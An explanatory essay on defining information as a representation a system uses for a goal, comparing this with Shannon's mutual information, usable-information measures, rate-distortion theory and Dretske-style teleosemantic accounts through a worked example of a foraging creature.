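# Information as representation in use: a comparison with Shannon information and teleosemantics

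## The definition and where it comes from

Some philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists hold a use-based definition of information, under which information is a representation that a system uses in pursuing a goal. A bird that dives for cover when a hawk appears has information about the hawk, because the hawk's arrival changed something inside the bird, that change set off the dive, and diving keeps the bird alive. The rings in a tree trunk vary with the tree's age at least as reliably, but they are not information for the tree because nothing in it responds to them, even though a forester can use them.

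The definition is related to two better-known views. Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory treats information as a statistical quantity that doesn't depend on a user or a goal. Teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, explains what a representation is about by the functions of whatever produces or uses it, which usually come from evolution or learning. The choice between these views affects what researchers can say about brains and artificial neural networks, because they can often decode a fact from a system's internal states even when the system doesn't use that fact.

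The use-based definition has no known founding text. It combines clauses from different writers, most of whom accepted only one or two of them.

### Three conditions and a simple creature

The definition sets three conditions. An internal state of the system must vary with some other state, usually one outside the system (dependence). Something in the system, which philosophers call the consumer, must respond to that internal state (use). And the response must serve some outcome that counts as success for the system (goal).

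A hypothetical creature has to find food, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The creature has two internal states, R and Q, each of which can point left or right. R matches the food's side 90% of the time, and the creature moves whichever way R points. Q always matches the food's side, but nothing in the creature responds to it.

Over a hundred trials the creature finds the food about ninety times. If an experimenter scrambled R so that it pointed left or right at random, the score would drop to about fifty. Scrambling Q would leave the score at ninety. R meets all three conditions and Q meets only dependence, so R is information for the creature and Q is not. An observer recording both states would rank Q above R, because Q always predicts the food's side correctly. It seems odd not to call the more accurate state information, and this is probably the most contestable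 consequence of the definition. The defence is that losing Q would make no difference to the creature.

*Structural, Referential, and Normative Information* (Zhou, 2021) starts from the everyday notion that information is something that signals carry, about something, for some use. This is the nearest thing to a statement of the whole definition. Zhou borrows an example from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which someone writes "I love you" and wants a person 3,000 miles away to learn of it soon. The message might arrive as gibberish, as readable words with a different meaning, or intact but a day late. Zhou takes these failures to be nested, because a message must have the right meaning to serve its purpose, and it cannot have the right meaning if the signals were garbled on the way.

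The use-based definition has a similar order, because the creature can rely on R to find food only if R varies with where the food is. The two accounts differ when the upper layers are missing. Zhou treats structure, reference and use as aspects of information, and finds the structural aspect even in a gamma-ray burst from a distant star system. On the use-based definition, a burst that no system responds to is not information.

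### Vehicle, content and the senses of "information"

"Representation" can mean either the thing that represents or what it represents. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, such as ink on a page or the firing of a group of neurons. The content is what the vehicle represents as being so. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, credit the word "vehicle" to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969). They follow the philosopher Fred Dretske in using "representation" for the vehicle alone. R's vehicle might be a cluster of cells inside the creature that is active for left and silent for right. When the cluster is active, its content is that the food is on the left.

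Under these definitions, "information is a representation" means that information is something physical that an experimenter could locate, record and disrupt. This differs from ordinary speech, where "the information" usually means what somebody learned and rarely the brain state that stores it.

"Information" has several meanings. In Shannon's theory it measures how much the state of one thing narrows down the possible states of another, and Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) lists three features of this statistical sense that make it a poor fit for much of biology. It is symmetrical, so the food's position carries as much information about R as R carries about the food's position. It is nearly everywhere, because almost any physical system correlates with something, and it cannot be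 false, because it is only a correlation.

Smoke in a forest means fire in another sense, which the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) called natural meaning. Natural meaning requires truth, so if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (Adams 2003) sets out the strict version of this requirement in Dretske's 1981 theory of information. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the signal, is 1. By that standard, R never carries the information that the food is on the left, because the probability given R is only 0.9, but Q does. Under the use-based definition, R carries that information and Q does not.

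Words and beliefs have content that can be false. If someone shouts "smoke!" where there is none, the word still means smoke, as Adams points out. A vervet monkey's snake alarm is inaccurate when no snake is coming. R seems to have this kind of content too, since on about ten trials in a hundred it indicates the wrong side and the creature goes hungry. The use-based definition takes its notion of dependence from the statistical sense, but its defenders want content that can be false, so use and goal have to supply what statistical dependence lacks.

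### Predecessors

Donald MacKay, a British physicist, came to the subject from cybernetics, the study of systems that control themselves using feedback from the results of their actions. In a 1969 book, he defined information as whatever alters an agent's "total state of readiness" for adaptive or goal-directed activity. He defined the meaning of a message as its "selective function" on the recipient's states of conditional readiness, so a message selects from the things the recipient might have been prepared to do in various circumstances. Winning and Bechtel stress that this differs from behaviourism, because a message need only change what the recipient is ready to do, even if the recipient's behaviour stays the same. On MacKay's account, R would still carry information if someone held the creature still, because it would still set which way the creature would head once free.

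So MacKay held the use condition, in the form of readiness, and the goal condition, but his account of dependence is incomplete. He wrote that information about X is what determines the form of one's readiness for X, which explains aboutness by the response and leaves out the link from the world to the internal state. Adams finds that MacKay does not adequately explain what makes information about one thing and not another. Miłkowski (2020), in *Thinking about Semantic Information*, objects that the bar for meaningful information is very low, since any receiver that can do anything in response to a message would have it, and that truth is not involved in any straightforward way. Both criticisms seem right, and they are reasons to state dependence separately in the composite definition.

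The most quoted phrase in this tradition comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who in *Form, Substance, and Difference* (1970) called the elementary unit of information "a difference which makes a difference". In his example, there are endlessly many differences within a piece of chalk and between it and everything else, and a person's senses select very few of them. Those few become information because they travel along neural pathways that have their own supply of energy and are, as Bateson put it, "ready to be triggered".

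Bateson's phrase requires dependence and a response, but not a goal. Bateson accepted the consequence, and in the same lecture described a heat engine as a sense organ triggered by a temperature difference and called that difference information. The phrase rules out Q, which makes no difference to anything. It would admit a state that tracked the food and only made the creature's skin flush, which the goal condition excludes.

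Kenneth Sayre, a philosopher who wrote on the subject from the 1960s to the 1980s, probably came closest to holding all three conditions. According to Winning and Bechtel, Sayre separated information in Shannon's technical sense from information with semantic content, and asked how an organism turns the first into the second. Organisms have to extract energy from their surroundings to stay alive. Their senses receive statistical information about distant objects, and perception discards most of it, keeping what bears on the organism's dealings with a particular object. Technical information becomes semantic in a loop of perceiving and acting, as the organism uses its internal states to engage with the object. Sayre thought an organism could, to a limited extent, get around using technical information alone, so some use comes before semantic content. On the composite definition, even that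 limited use would qualify.

Biologists needed a definition that would cover genes and weather as well as brains. Jablonka (2002), in *Information*, proposed that a source becomes an informational input when a receiver that interprets it can react to its form, and to variations in that form, "in a functional manner". This covers evolved signals such as alarm calls and also cues that nobody sent. The definition includes use explicitly, and includes a goal through the word "functional". It only partly requires dependence, because the receiver's reaction has to vary with the source but the source need not vary with anything else. Jablonka also locates the information differently, since in the creature's case the informational input would be the smell of the food, and R would be part of the machinery that reacts to it. Mann (2018), in *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information*, extends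 the functional approach to Shannon's measure, so that even the quantity of information is relative to the function of its user.

The title of a 2011 chapter by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman, *What's information for an organism or intelligent machine*, refers to the user of information. Sloman calls the everyday notion "Austen information", after Jane Austen, who wrote of information in the sense of meaning more than a century before Shannon. A reader of the mathematics site Plus, linking to Sloman's page on the subject, commented that talk of organisms using information is almost always about information in Austen's sense. Both emphasize use, but the contrast between Austen and Shannon does not by itself explain how content depends on the world or what counts as using it successfully.

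Dennett returned to this question over half a century. Dennett's 1969 book distinguished storage that is information only because outside users can interpret it from "intelligent storage", which is for the system itself. Storage counted as intelligent if the resulting behaviour suited the system's needs. This test combines use and goal, and it is enough to distinguish R from Q. *A Difference That Makes a Difference* (Dennett, 2017) takes a bacterium as the base case of meaning. The bacterium moves towards food, and this response has meaning because it matters to the bacterium's wellbeing. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask for a sentence that translates the meaning exactly.

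In a book of the same year Dennett defined semantic information as "design worth getting", meaning roughly whatever a receiver could profit from picking up. Dennett (2020), in *Comment on "Thinking about Semantic Information"*, gives the example of a wagon with spoked wheels rolling through an ancient town. Light from the wheels reaches the eyes of a dog, a donkey, a fisherman and a boy, but only the boy gets the idea, and soon the town is making spoked wheels. Dennett says that the information was in the light all along, though the dog could not use it. So even Dennett sometimes applies the word to something no one has yet used. On the stricter wording, the light depended on the wheels, but there was information about spoked wheels only once the boy had a state he could use.

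Dennett also held that semantic information need not be encoded to be stored or passed on, which is awkward for a definition that equates information with a representation. He argued that four people can share the information that a Frenchman committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, though one did it, one saw it, and two read about it in different languages. Miłkowski replies that this shows only that different encodings can be true under the same conditions, and that each of the four still needs some physical vehicle. That reply looks correct. Dennett answers by granting that every nervous system involved does some coding, but he denies that there is any one code, or any useful number of bits, for what the four have in common.

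### Is the definition circular?

The most serious early objection is that the use-based definition becomes circular if "representation" is understood as in Dretske's later theory, from 1988. In that theory, a representation is a vehicle whose function is to carry information about what it represents. The use-based definition would then define information as a vehicle that a system uses and whose function is to carry information.

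Versions of this charge are older than the composite wording. Dennett wrote in 1969 that something is a message or signal only when it goes on to have effects in a "self-contained intentional system", which is something that already has states about the world. Adams objects that information then can't explain where such systems come from without circularity. John Searle argued more generally in 1980 that symbols in a computer are about something only because people with minds give them a meaning, which would make it backwards to explain minds by information.

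We can avoid the circularity by taking dependence as the primitive notion. That R matches the food's side 90% of the time is a fact about frequencies, which we can state without the words "information", "representation" or "about". Adams gives examples where such facts don't depend on a mind: radiation from the Big Bang crossed space long before anyone detected it, and fingerprints are on the gun before anyone lifts them. Likewise, "the creature uses R" means that forcing R to point left would send the creature left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a parallel point about theories built on senders and receivers, which avoid circularity if they define both roles by what causes what. Miłkowski reports general agreement that an account of semantic information has to begin from non-semantic information.

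If dependence is already "information" in Shannon's sense, the repaired definition covers only one kind of information. The biologist David Haig uses the terms differently. In *Haig's 'strange inversion of reasoning' (Dennett) and Making sense* (Haig and Dennett 2017), an interpreter is a mechanism that uses information in choice. Information therefore comes before its use, and the product of interpretation is "meaning". Someone who prefers Haig's terms can accept everything about R and Q and disagree only about which of them to call information. The choice makes little substantive difference as long as each argument keeps to one usage.

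The goal condition is harder to establish. If a creature has a goal only because an observer describes it that way, then this condition depends on a mind, and Searle's objection still applies. MacKay answered that an animal's needs, and its capacities for meeting them, are physical facts about the animal. That is plausible for a creature that starves if it fails to get food, but much less obvious for a machine.

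Dependence is also too broad to determine what R represents. R varies with the side the food is on, but also with the side the smell comes from and with every other link in the chain between the food and the cells. Frequencies alone therefore do not make R represent the food rather than the smell.

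## What Shannon information measures and what it leaves out

Frequencies determine how strongly R depends on the food's side, but not what R represents. Shannon's theory provides the standard measure of this dependence. The theory came out of telephone and telegraph engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) described the basic problem as reproducing in one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected in another.

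Shannon's model has five parts. A source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and a channel such as a wire carries the signal, often adding noise. A receiver turns the signal back into a message for the destination, the person or thing the message is for. Engineers have to build the system before they know which message the source will produce, so they need to know the possible messages and their probabilities. They don't need to know whether a message is true, because a false sentence uses as much of the channel's capacity as an equally probable true one.

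### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that always lands heads has 0, and a choice among four equally likely messages has 2. Shannon showed that entropy is the lowest average number of binary digits per symbol that a code can achieve. In one of his examples, a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses shorter strings for more common letters and averages exactly 1.75 digits per letter.

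Conditional entropy, H(F|R), is the average uncertainty about one variable that remains when the other is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing it makes:

I(F;R) = H(F) − H(F|R)

Let F be the side the food is on. Both sides are equally likely, so H(F) is 1 bit. Whichever way R points, the food is there with probability 0.9, which leaves an uncertainty of H(0.1) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. R therefore carries 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits about F. Q leaves no uncertainty, so it carries the full 1 bit.

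A state that is right nine times in ten carries only about half a bit. Shannon discussed a similar case, in which a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. Because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong, the correct amount to subtract is the conditional entropy, 81 bits a second, which leaves 919. Subtracting only the ten expected errors would give 990, but the same method would credit a completely random channel with 500 bits a second, since half its digits would be right by chance. Likewise, the creature would have had about fifty of its ninety successes by guessing.

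So the idle state Q scores almost twice as high as the state the creature lives by.

### Why the measure can't replace the definition

Suppose R matches the food's side only 10% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is the same as before, so R still carries 0.531 bits. But a creature that always goes to the side R indicates will find the food much less often than if it tossed a coin.

This happens because relabelling the signals doesn't change the mutual information. Shannon noted that the rate of transmission stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of the signals, and swapping left and right is one such transformation. Engineers want this property because they can design a receiver that swaps the labels back. The creature's wiring is fixed, so the swap determines whether it eats or starves. The 0.531 bits describe what a suitably wired creature could do with R.

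Mutual information is also symmetric. It equals H(R) − H(R|F), and it equals H(F) + H(R) − H(F,R), where H(F,R) is the entropy of the pair. For the creature, the last form gives 1 + 1 − 1.469, again 0.531 bits. Shannon described this form as, in a sense, the number of bits common to the two variables. Because these bits are common to both, we can't use the measure to determine which variable is about the other. Use has a direction, because the creature relies on R to reach the food and nothing relies on the food to find out about R.

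Shannon's model includes a receiver and a destination, but mutual information can be calculated from just the joint probabilities of two variables. *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation* (Mann, 2023) mentions cosmologists who use it to measure the correlation between the shapes of galaxies and their surroundings, without assuming that galaxies send anything.

Neuroscientists often use the measure without saying what receives the information. Nizami (2019), in *Information Theory is Abused in Neuroscience*, searched 115 publications for the parts of Shannon's system. Many identified none, and only four named a destination. Some treated the neuron as the transmitter, some as the channel, and some as both. Nizami argues that the real destination is the experimenter, and concludes that the calculations are meaningless. That conclusion is too strong, because the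 mutual information between a stimulus and a count of nerve impulses is well defined no matter who computes it. But it does not follow that anything in the animal received that many bits.

Rathkopf, in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, proposes counting only information that the receiver can exploit. In the paper's example, a nocturnal animal's surroundings are bright half the time, at dusk a quarter of the time and dark a quarter of the time. A sensory neuron has a separate state for each condition, so it carries 1.5 bits. But the motor neuron it drives responds identically to the states for dusk and dark. If those two states count as one, the figure falls to 1 bit. Rathkopf calls the correlation that this leaves out an "idle correlation" because, although it is real and even causal, it does nothing to explain the animal's behaviour.

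The same correction ranks R and Q correctly. Nothing in the creature distinguishes one state of Q from the other, so Q's 1 bit falls to 0, while R keeps its 0.531 bits. However, the reversed R also keeps 0.531 bits, because the creature still responds differently to its two states. Counting only the differences that the receiver responds to therefore takes account of use, but not of whether that use succeeds.

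Rathkopf's own definition goes further. Under it, an object conveys information if it correlates with something biologically relevant to the organism and some receiver mechanism has the function of exploiting that correlation to realise a biological capacity. This definition includes dependence, use and a biological form of goal, and it is at least as close to the whole use-based definition as Zhou's account. Rathkopf offers it as a way to interpret claims such as the claim that H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, transmits 81 bits per second. To get that figure, experimenters had to know that H1 helps control horizontal flight so they could decide which stimuli to show and which of the neuron's activity to treat as noise.

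### Whose probabilities?

Mutual information also depends on a probability distribution that someone has to choose. Suppose the creature moves to a meadow where the food is on the left 90% of the time. Its cells work as before, so R is still correct 90% of the time on each side, but R now carries only 0.211 bits because there is less uncertainty to remove. The creature could also find the food 90% of the time by always going left, so R carries some information about the food, but following it is no more successful than always going left.

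The correct figure depends on whether we count trials from today, from the creature's whole life, or from the lives of its ancestors. This is an example of the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability. A single event has a probability only as a member of some class of events, and it usually belongs to many classes. The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised this problem against Dretske, who wanted the information in a signal to be an objective fact, independent of any user.

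In the 2018 paper on functional information, Mann argues that bringing in the user solves the problem. If a rat has learned that a bell precedes food, the relevant class is the set of bells it heard while learning, because those bells produced its present response. For the creature, the relevant trials would be the ones that shaped its habit of following R. The choice is principled, but it makes the quantity of information depend on history, and Mann leaves open how to determine when the learning period begins and ends. A creature with the same wiring that came into existence by accident would have no history, and therefore no relevant trials.

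### Processing cannot add mutual information

A result known as the data processing inequality creates a different difficulty. Suppose the food's side F affects some sensory cells S, and a later stage T computes its state from S alone. An observer who knows both S and T has a certain amount of information about F, which we can split up in two ways:

I(F; S,T) = I(F;S) + I(F;T|S)

I(F; S,T) = I(F;T) + I(F;S|T)

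The term I(F;T|S) is what T adds for someone who already knows S. It is zero, since T depends on F only through S. Both lines describe the same total, so

I(F;S) = I(F;T) + I(F;S|T)

The last term cannot be negative, because on average, learning something never increases uncertainty. Therefore I(F;T) cannot be larger than I(F;S). Shannon stated this result for communication systems, saying that no operation on the received signal can increase the rate, even if the operation involves chance.

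Light from an object reaches the brain through the retinas, so later stages of visual processing cannot hold more mutual information about the object than the retinas do. Memory and the other senses can add information, but only because they are additional sources. By this measure, the visual parts of the brain could at best avoid losing information, which makes it hard to see why animals spend energy on them.

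Mutual information does not measure whether the part of a creature that needs information can use it. Suppose the creature has two sensory cells, A and B, each active half the time, and the food is on the left exactly when A and B are in the same state. Neither cell alone carries any information about where the food is, but together they carry 1 bit. A third cell, C, that becomes active when A and B match also carries 1 bit. Computing C therefore adds no mutual information, but it makes the whole bit available to a motor neuron that can only add up its inputs and respond above a threshold. Using C, that neuron could steer the right way every time, whereas using A and B it could get at most three of the four equally likely combinations right.

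### Information for a limited decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure that credits this kind of processing. Mutual information assumes an observer who can compute anything. Xu and colleagues replace that observer with a restricted set of predictors, V. Each predictor f takes an observation x and assigns probabilities to the possible values of y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the smallest average error, in bits, that predictors in the set can reach:

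H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here E is the average over cases, and "inf" means the lowest value that the set can attain or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors get no observation. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. Suppose instead that V contains only logistic predictors, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Then A and B together provide 0 usable bits about the food, because no such predictor has a lower average error than one that always gives each side a probability of one half. C provides 1 bit. Computing C therefore created a bit of usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. The size of the gain depends on V. Predictors that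 applied a threshold to the sum, as the motor neuron does, could already get about 0.31 bits from A and B.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with encryption. An intercepted, encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decipher it, but it is nearly worthless to a reader without that computing power until someone decrypts it. Their measure is also asymmetric. Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so X can be a good guide to Y even when Y is a poor guide to X.

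More recent work applies the idea to artificial systems. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* points out that a learned representation may carry a lot of information about a variable but encode it so nonlinearly that little of it is usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative when a predictor would have done better to ignore its input. For example, R provides log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, on trials where it is right and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, on trials where it is wrong. The average over all trials is again 0.531 bits. The negative value is as close as these measures come to misrepresentation, but it means only that R made the true side look less likely. We would still need an account of content to say that R was false.

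Information can be usable without being used. Q still provides 1 bit for any set of predictors that includes "the food is where Q points". For the measure to match the use-based definition, V would have to contain only what the creature's own consumer can do, which is to treat R as 90% reliable or to ignore it. (Xu and colleagues require that predictors can ignore their input, so that the average never falls below zero.) With that set, R provides 0.531 bits. The reversed R provides 0 because ignoring it gives better predictions than following it, and Q provides 0 because the consumer cannot read it. A defender of the use-based definition would want these results, but they come entirely from the choice of V, which only a study of the creature could justify.

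*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer with limited computation can learn from data. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games using only the rules and practice against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe. Since deterministic processing can't add information, Shannon's theory appears to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that the theory misses something.

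They divide the content of data into a part that looks random to the limited observer and a part whose structure the observer can learn. They call the amount of structure epiplexity. Roughly, it is the size of the model that, within a fixed computing budget, gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves data with high entropy and almost no epiplexity. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by a few fixed rules, an observer with unlimited computation could simulate every cell. A limited observer does better to learn about the shapes that form and move across the grid, and so learns more structure than the rules contain.

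Epiplexity depends on the observer, as usable information does, but Finzi and colleagues keep it independent of any particular task because they want to compare training data before anyone knows what the trained model will be for. So a measure can depend on the observer without involving a goal. An observer could extract a great deal of structure from data that is irrelevant to anything it is trying to do.

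### The cost of errors

Goals do enter the mathematics in a part of Shannon's work that philosophers discuss less often. A continuous quantity such as a sound wave would take infinitely many digits to transmit exactly, so engineers must decide how much inaccuracy they will accept. Shannon represented this decision with a function that measures how undesirable it is to receive y when the source sent x. For speech, this could be the proportion of words that listeners get wrong.

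The theory that grew from this, rate-distortion theory, asks for the smallest amount of mutual information that keeps the average cost at or below some level D:

rate(D) = min I(X;Y), over all ways of making Y depend on X with average cost ≤ D

For a two-way choice with equal odds, where each error has a distortion of 1, the minimum rate is 1 − H(D) bits for any average distortion D up to one half. To get the creature to the food 90% of the time, an internal state must carry at least 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits, which is exactly what R carries. The reversed R has the same rate but an average distortion of 0.9, so average distortion distinguishes two states that mutual information does not.

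The cost function can also penalize some errors more than others. If a wrong turn to the left led into a spider's web and a wrong turn to the right only wasted time, the creature would do better with a state that led to fewer wrong turns to the left, even if it led to more errors overall. The best internal state would change even though the food and its smell had not. This is much closer to the use-based definition, in which success depends on what the system is trying to achieve.

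The theory takes the cost function as given, which makes it hard to apply to living things. Mann describes two attempts. Pablo Iglesias modelled slime mould cells, which gather when food is scarce by following a chemical trail. In his model the cost grows with the angle between the cell's path and the correct direction, but nobody knows how steeply it should grow. Chris Sims used data from an experiment in which people sorted lines by length. He tried three cost functions of increasing complexity, and each fitted the answers better than the last. More complex functions usually fit better, so this is weak evidence that people's perception uses any of them. In both cases researchers have to infer both the costs and the organism's expectations from the same behaviour. For example, an animal that turns left too often may be avoiding a costly mistake, or it may expect the food to be on the left.

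### Is communication theory blind to content?

Philosophers commonly say that Shannon's theory has nothing to do with meaning, but Mann thinks this rests partly on a misreading. Shannon did write that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", but he was referring to the messages that people feed into the system. An engineer need not know what a telegram means to its sender. The pulses on the wire still stand for the telegram's letters, which the receiver has to recover from them.

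In Mann's example, a sender reports coin tosses using 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After heads, tails, heads, the signal is 101. To explain how the receiver reproduces the right sequence, we have to mention that 101 stands for that sequence. Engineers also say that code strings "represent" or "describe" what the source produced. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose introduction accompanied the 1949 book edition of Shannon's theory, warned readers not to confuse information with meaning. But he added in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that the engineering side was not necessarily irrelevant to the semantic side.

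Mann also separates mutual information from communication theory as a whole. Biologists distinguish signals, which evolved to inform a receiver, from cues, which a receiver merely exploits. A honeybee's waggle dance is a signal to other bees about where food is, while the sun's position, which bees use to navigate, is a cue. Mann agrees that mutual information does not distinguish signals from cues, but some theorems of communication theory apply only to signals. For example, Shannon's theorem about noisy channels concerns how reliably a sender can get a message through by choosing a good code, so it does not apply to the sun's position, which no sender encodes for bees.

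One objection is that encoding only turns some symbols into others, which does not give them meaning. Mann agrees but argues that the content comes from the sender and receiver being designed together for a shared task. Dennett compared Shannon's measure to counting quarts without saying whether they are quarts of paint, wine or milk. Mann replies that this is true of a channel's capacity, but that once we specify a source and a code, we can also use the theory to determine what each signal stands for.

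Mann is right about what Shannon wrote and that mutual information is only one of the theory's tools. But if content comes from joint design, the equations do not supply it. In engineering, people decide what the code is, what the receiver should do and which errors matter, and the theory starts from those decisions. Mann accordingly concludes only that theories of representation should have to account for the signals that engineers describe, and allows that someone might still explain the talk of representation away.

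The smell of food is a cue, because food did not evolve to help the creature find it. R is more like a signal, since the cells that produce it and the muscles that respond to it belong to one animal and presumably evolved together. A biologist could use communication theory to describe this arrangement in detail, including how reliable R is and how much its errors harm the animal. But no engineer specified the arrangement, so the biologist would first have to find out what the receiver is and what counts as an error.

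## How a representation depends on the state it represents

The biologist can't decide what counts as an error without knowing which state of the world R represents on a given trial. An average such as mutual information doesn't identify that state. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, imagines two messages, one about a grandmother's stroke and the other about a daughter's wedding. An engineer could average the amounts of information in the messages, but not their contents.

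The dependence condition therefore has to link a particular internal state, such as R pointing left, to a particular state of the world, such as the food being on the left. Philosophers have proposed several relations for this link, ranging roughly from weak to strong.

### From correlation to counterfactuals

The weakest candidate is correlation in the sense that two states have in fact occurred together, which includes coincidences. A state unrelated to the food has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the food's side in each of five trials, so a creature with a few hundred such states would probably have several that matched. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, therefore require the correlation to be reliable, meaning that it would continue to hold in some range of future and hypothetical circumstances.

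On a probabilistic account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if that state is more probable given the signal than without it. A ringing doorbell raises the probability that there is a visitor, even though children sometimes ring and run away. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, distinguishes how much a signal changes a probability from the resulting probability. Suppose an eagle is nearby 1% of the time, but 10% of the time when a monkey gives its eagle alarm. The alarm makes an eagle ten times as probable, but nine in ten alarms are still false.

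Raising the probability of a state is still not enough to represent it. Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that activity in a person's light-sensitive cells raises the probability that the sun is out, that the person is awake and that the shops are open.

Requiring causation rules out the shops, because open shops do not activate the cells, but it also rules out some useful cases. Low air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows, but the storm does not cause the reading. On a causal account, the reading represents the pressure, even if a sailor who consults the barometer cares only about the storm. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, finds the same split among theories that appeal to functions. A state whose function is to be an effect of something can differ in content from a state whose function is to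 vary with it.

Counterfactual dependence means that if the food had not been on the left, R would not have pointed left. Cohen and Meskin define information as this kind of dependence. The definition excludes coincidences. In an example of Dretske's, a thermometer reading 72°F carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be at 72°F, because a change in the other room would not have changed the reading. The definition also excludes some real causes. Suppose a room at 70°F causes a thermometer to read 70, but an angel would have moved the thermometer to 70 if the room had been colder. The thermometer would have read 70 in either case, so its reading does not carry the information that the room is at 70°F. Cohen and Meskin allow that the reading might carry the information that either the room is at 70°F or an angel moved the thermometer.

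### Dretske's certainty condition

Dretske's requirement that the signal make the state of affairs certain is the strictest of these proposals. The full definition, from the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, also allows for what the receiver already knows, written k:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Suppose a chess player knows that the opponent's knight is on one of two squares. For that player, a signal that the knight is not on the first square carries the information that it is on the second. For someone without that knowledge, the same signal carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

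Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both, because the probability of both is only 0.83 if the two are independent. Second, Dretske wants information to survive copying, so that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With two links at 0.91, the probability of A given C can fall below the threshold. Third, Dretske wants information to be what makes knowledge possible, and someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and six white balls does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

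The first two arguments show that a fixed threshold below 1 causes problems, but they don't apply to an account in which dependence comes in degrees. If each of several cells copied the previous one imperfectly, the creature would find less food with every extra cell, and we wouldn't need to identify a link at which the information vanished. The third argument matters only to those who want to define knowledge in terms of information.

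Hardly anything in nature meets the requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called the requirement a mistake partly for this reason. Scarantino lists six ordinary examples from the sciences of the mind, including alarm calls, frowns and deer tracks, and finds that none meets it. Dretske later dropped his further demand that the correlation rest on a law of nature, but he still required the correlation to be perfect.

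Dretske replies to such worries by appealing to what he calls channel conditions, the stable background we hold fixed when we ask what a signal depends on. A voltmeter's spring could soften, but engineers assign this a probability of zero when they work out what the reading shows.

Suppose R's mistakes come from the wind. On 80 of every 100 trials the air is still and R always matches the food's side. On the other 20 the wind scatters the smell and R points left or right at random, so it is right on about ten of them and about 90 overall. R meets Dretske's standard after all if still air is a channel condition, and never meets it otherwise. Dretske concedes that there is an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what counts as a channel condition. Still air would be hard to defend as one when the wind blows on a fifth of all trials, and Scarantino and Piccinini raise the same difficulty about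 the children at the door.

### The problem of error

A frog snaps at flies and at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Both activate the same internal state. If a state represents whatever it depends on, this one represents "fly or pellet", so it is true even when a pellet activates it. We can add anything else that activates the state to the list, and then the state is never wrong.

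A state that is supposed to mean "dog" can have causes other than dogs, a difficulty that Jerry Fodor's 1984 discussion made famous as the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives several examples. A fox in bad light might activate the state, and so might a drug, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Whenever a dog activates it, so does the image of the dog on the retina. Not all of these cases involve mistakes. As the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out, someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the question has no false belief, but a theory still has to explain why the thought is not about the question.

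Dretske's condition fails in a different way. It doesn't allow a signal to carry the information that there is a fly when there isn't one, so if a state's content were simply the information it carries, the state could never misrepresent anything.

One response is to count only what activates the state under normal conditions. Twelve rings mean that a tree was twelve years old, provided that bad weather never stopped it from adding a ring. Similarly, nobody mistakes a fox for a dog at close range in good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several of Fodor's objections to this response. Dogs produce a retinal image in good light too, so the state could still mean the retinal image. It might also mean "dog in good light". And even if it means "dog" in good light, we still need a reason to think it means the same in the dark, where foxes also activate it.

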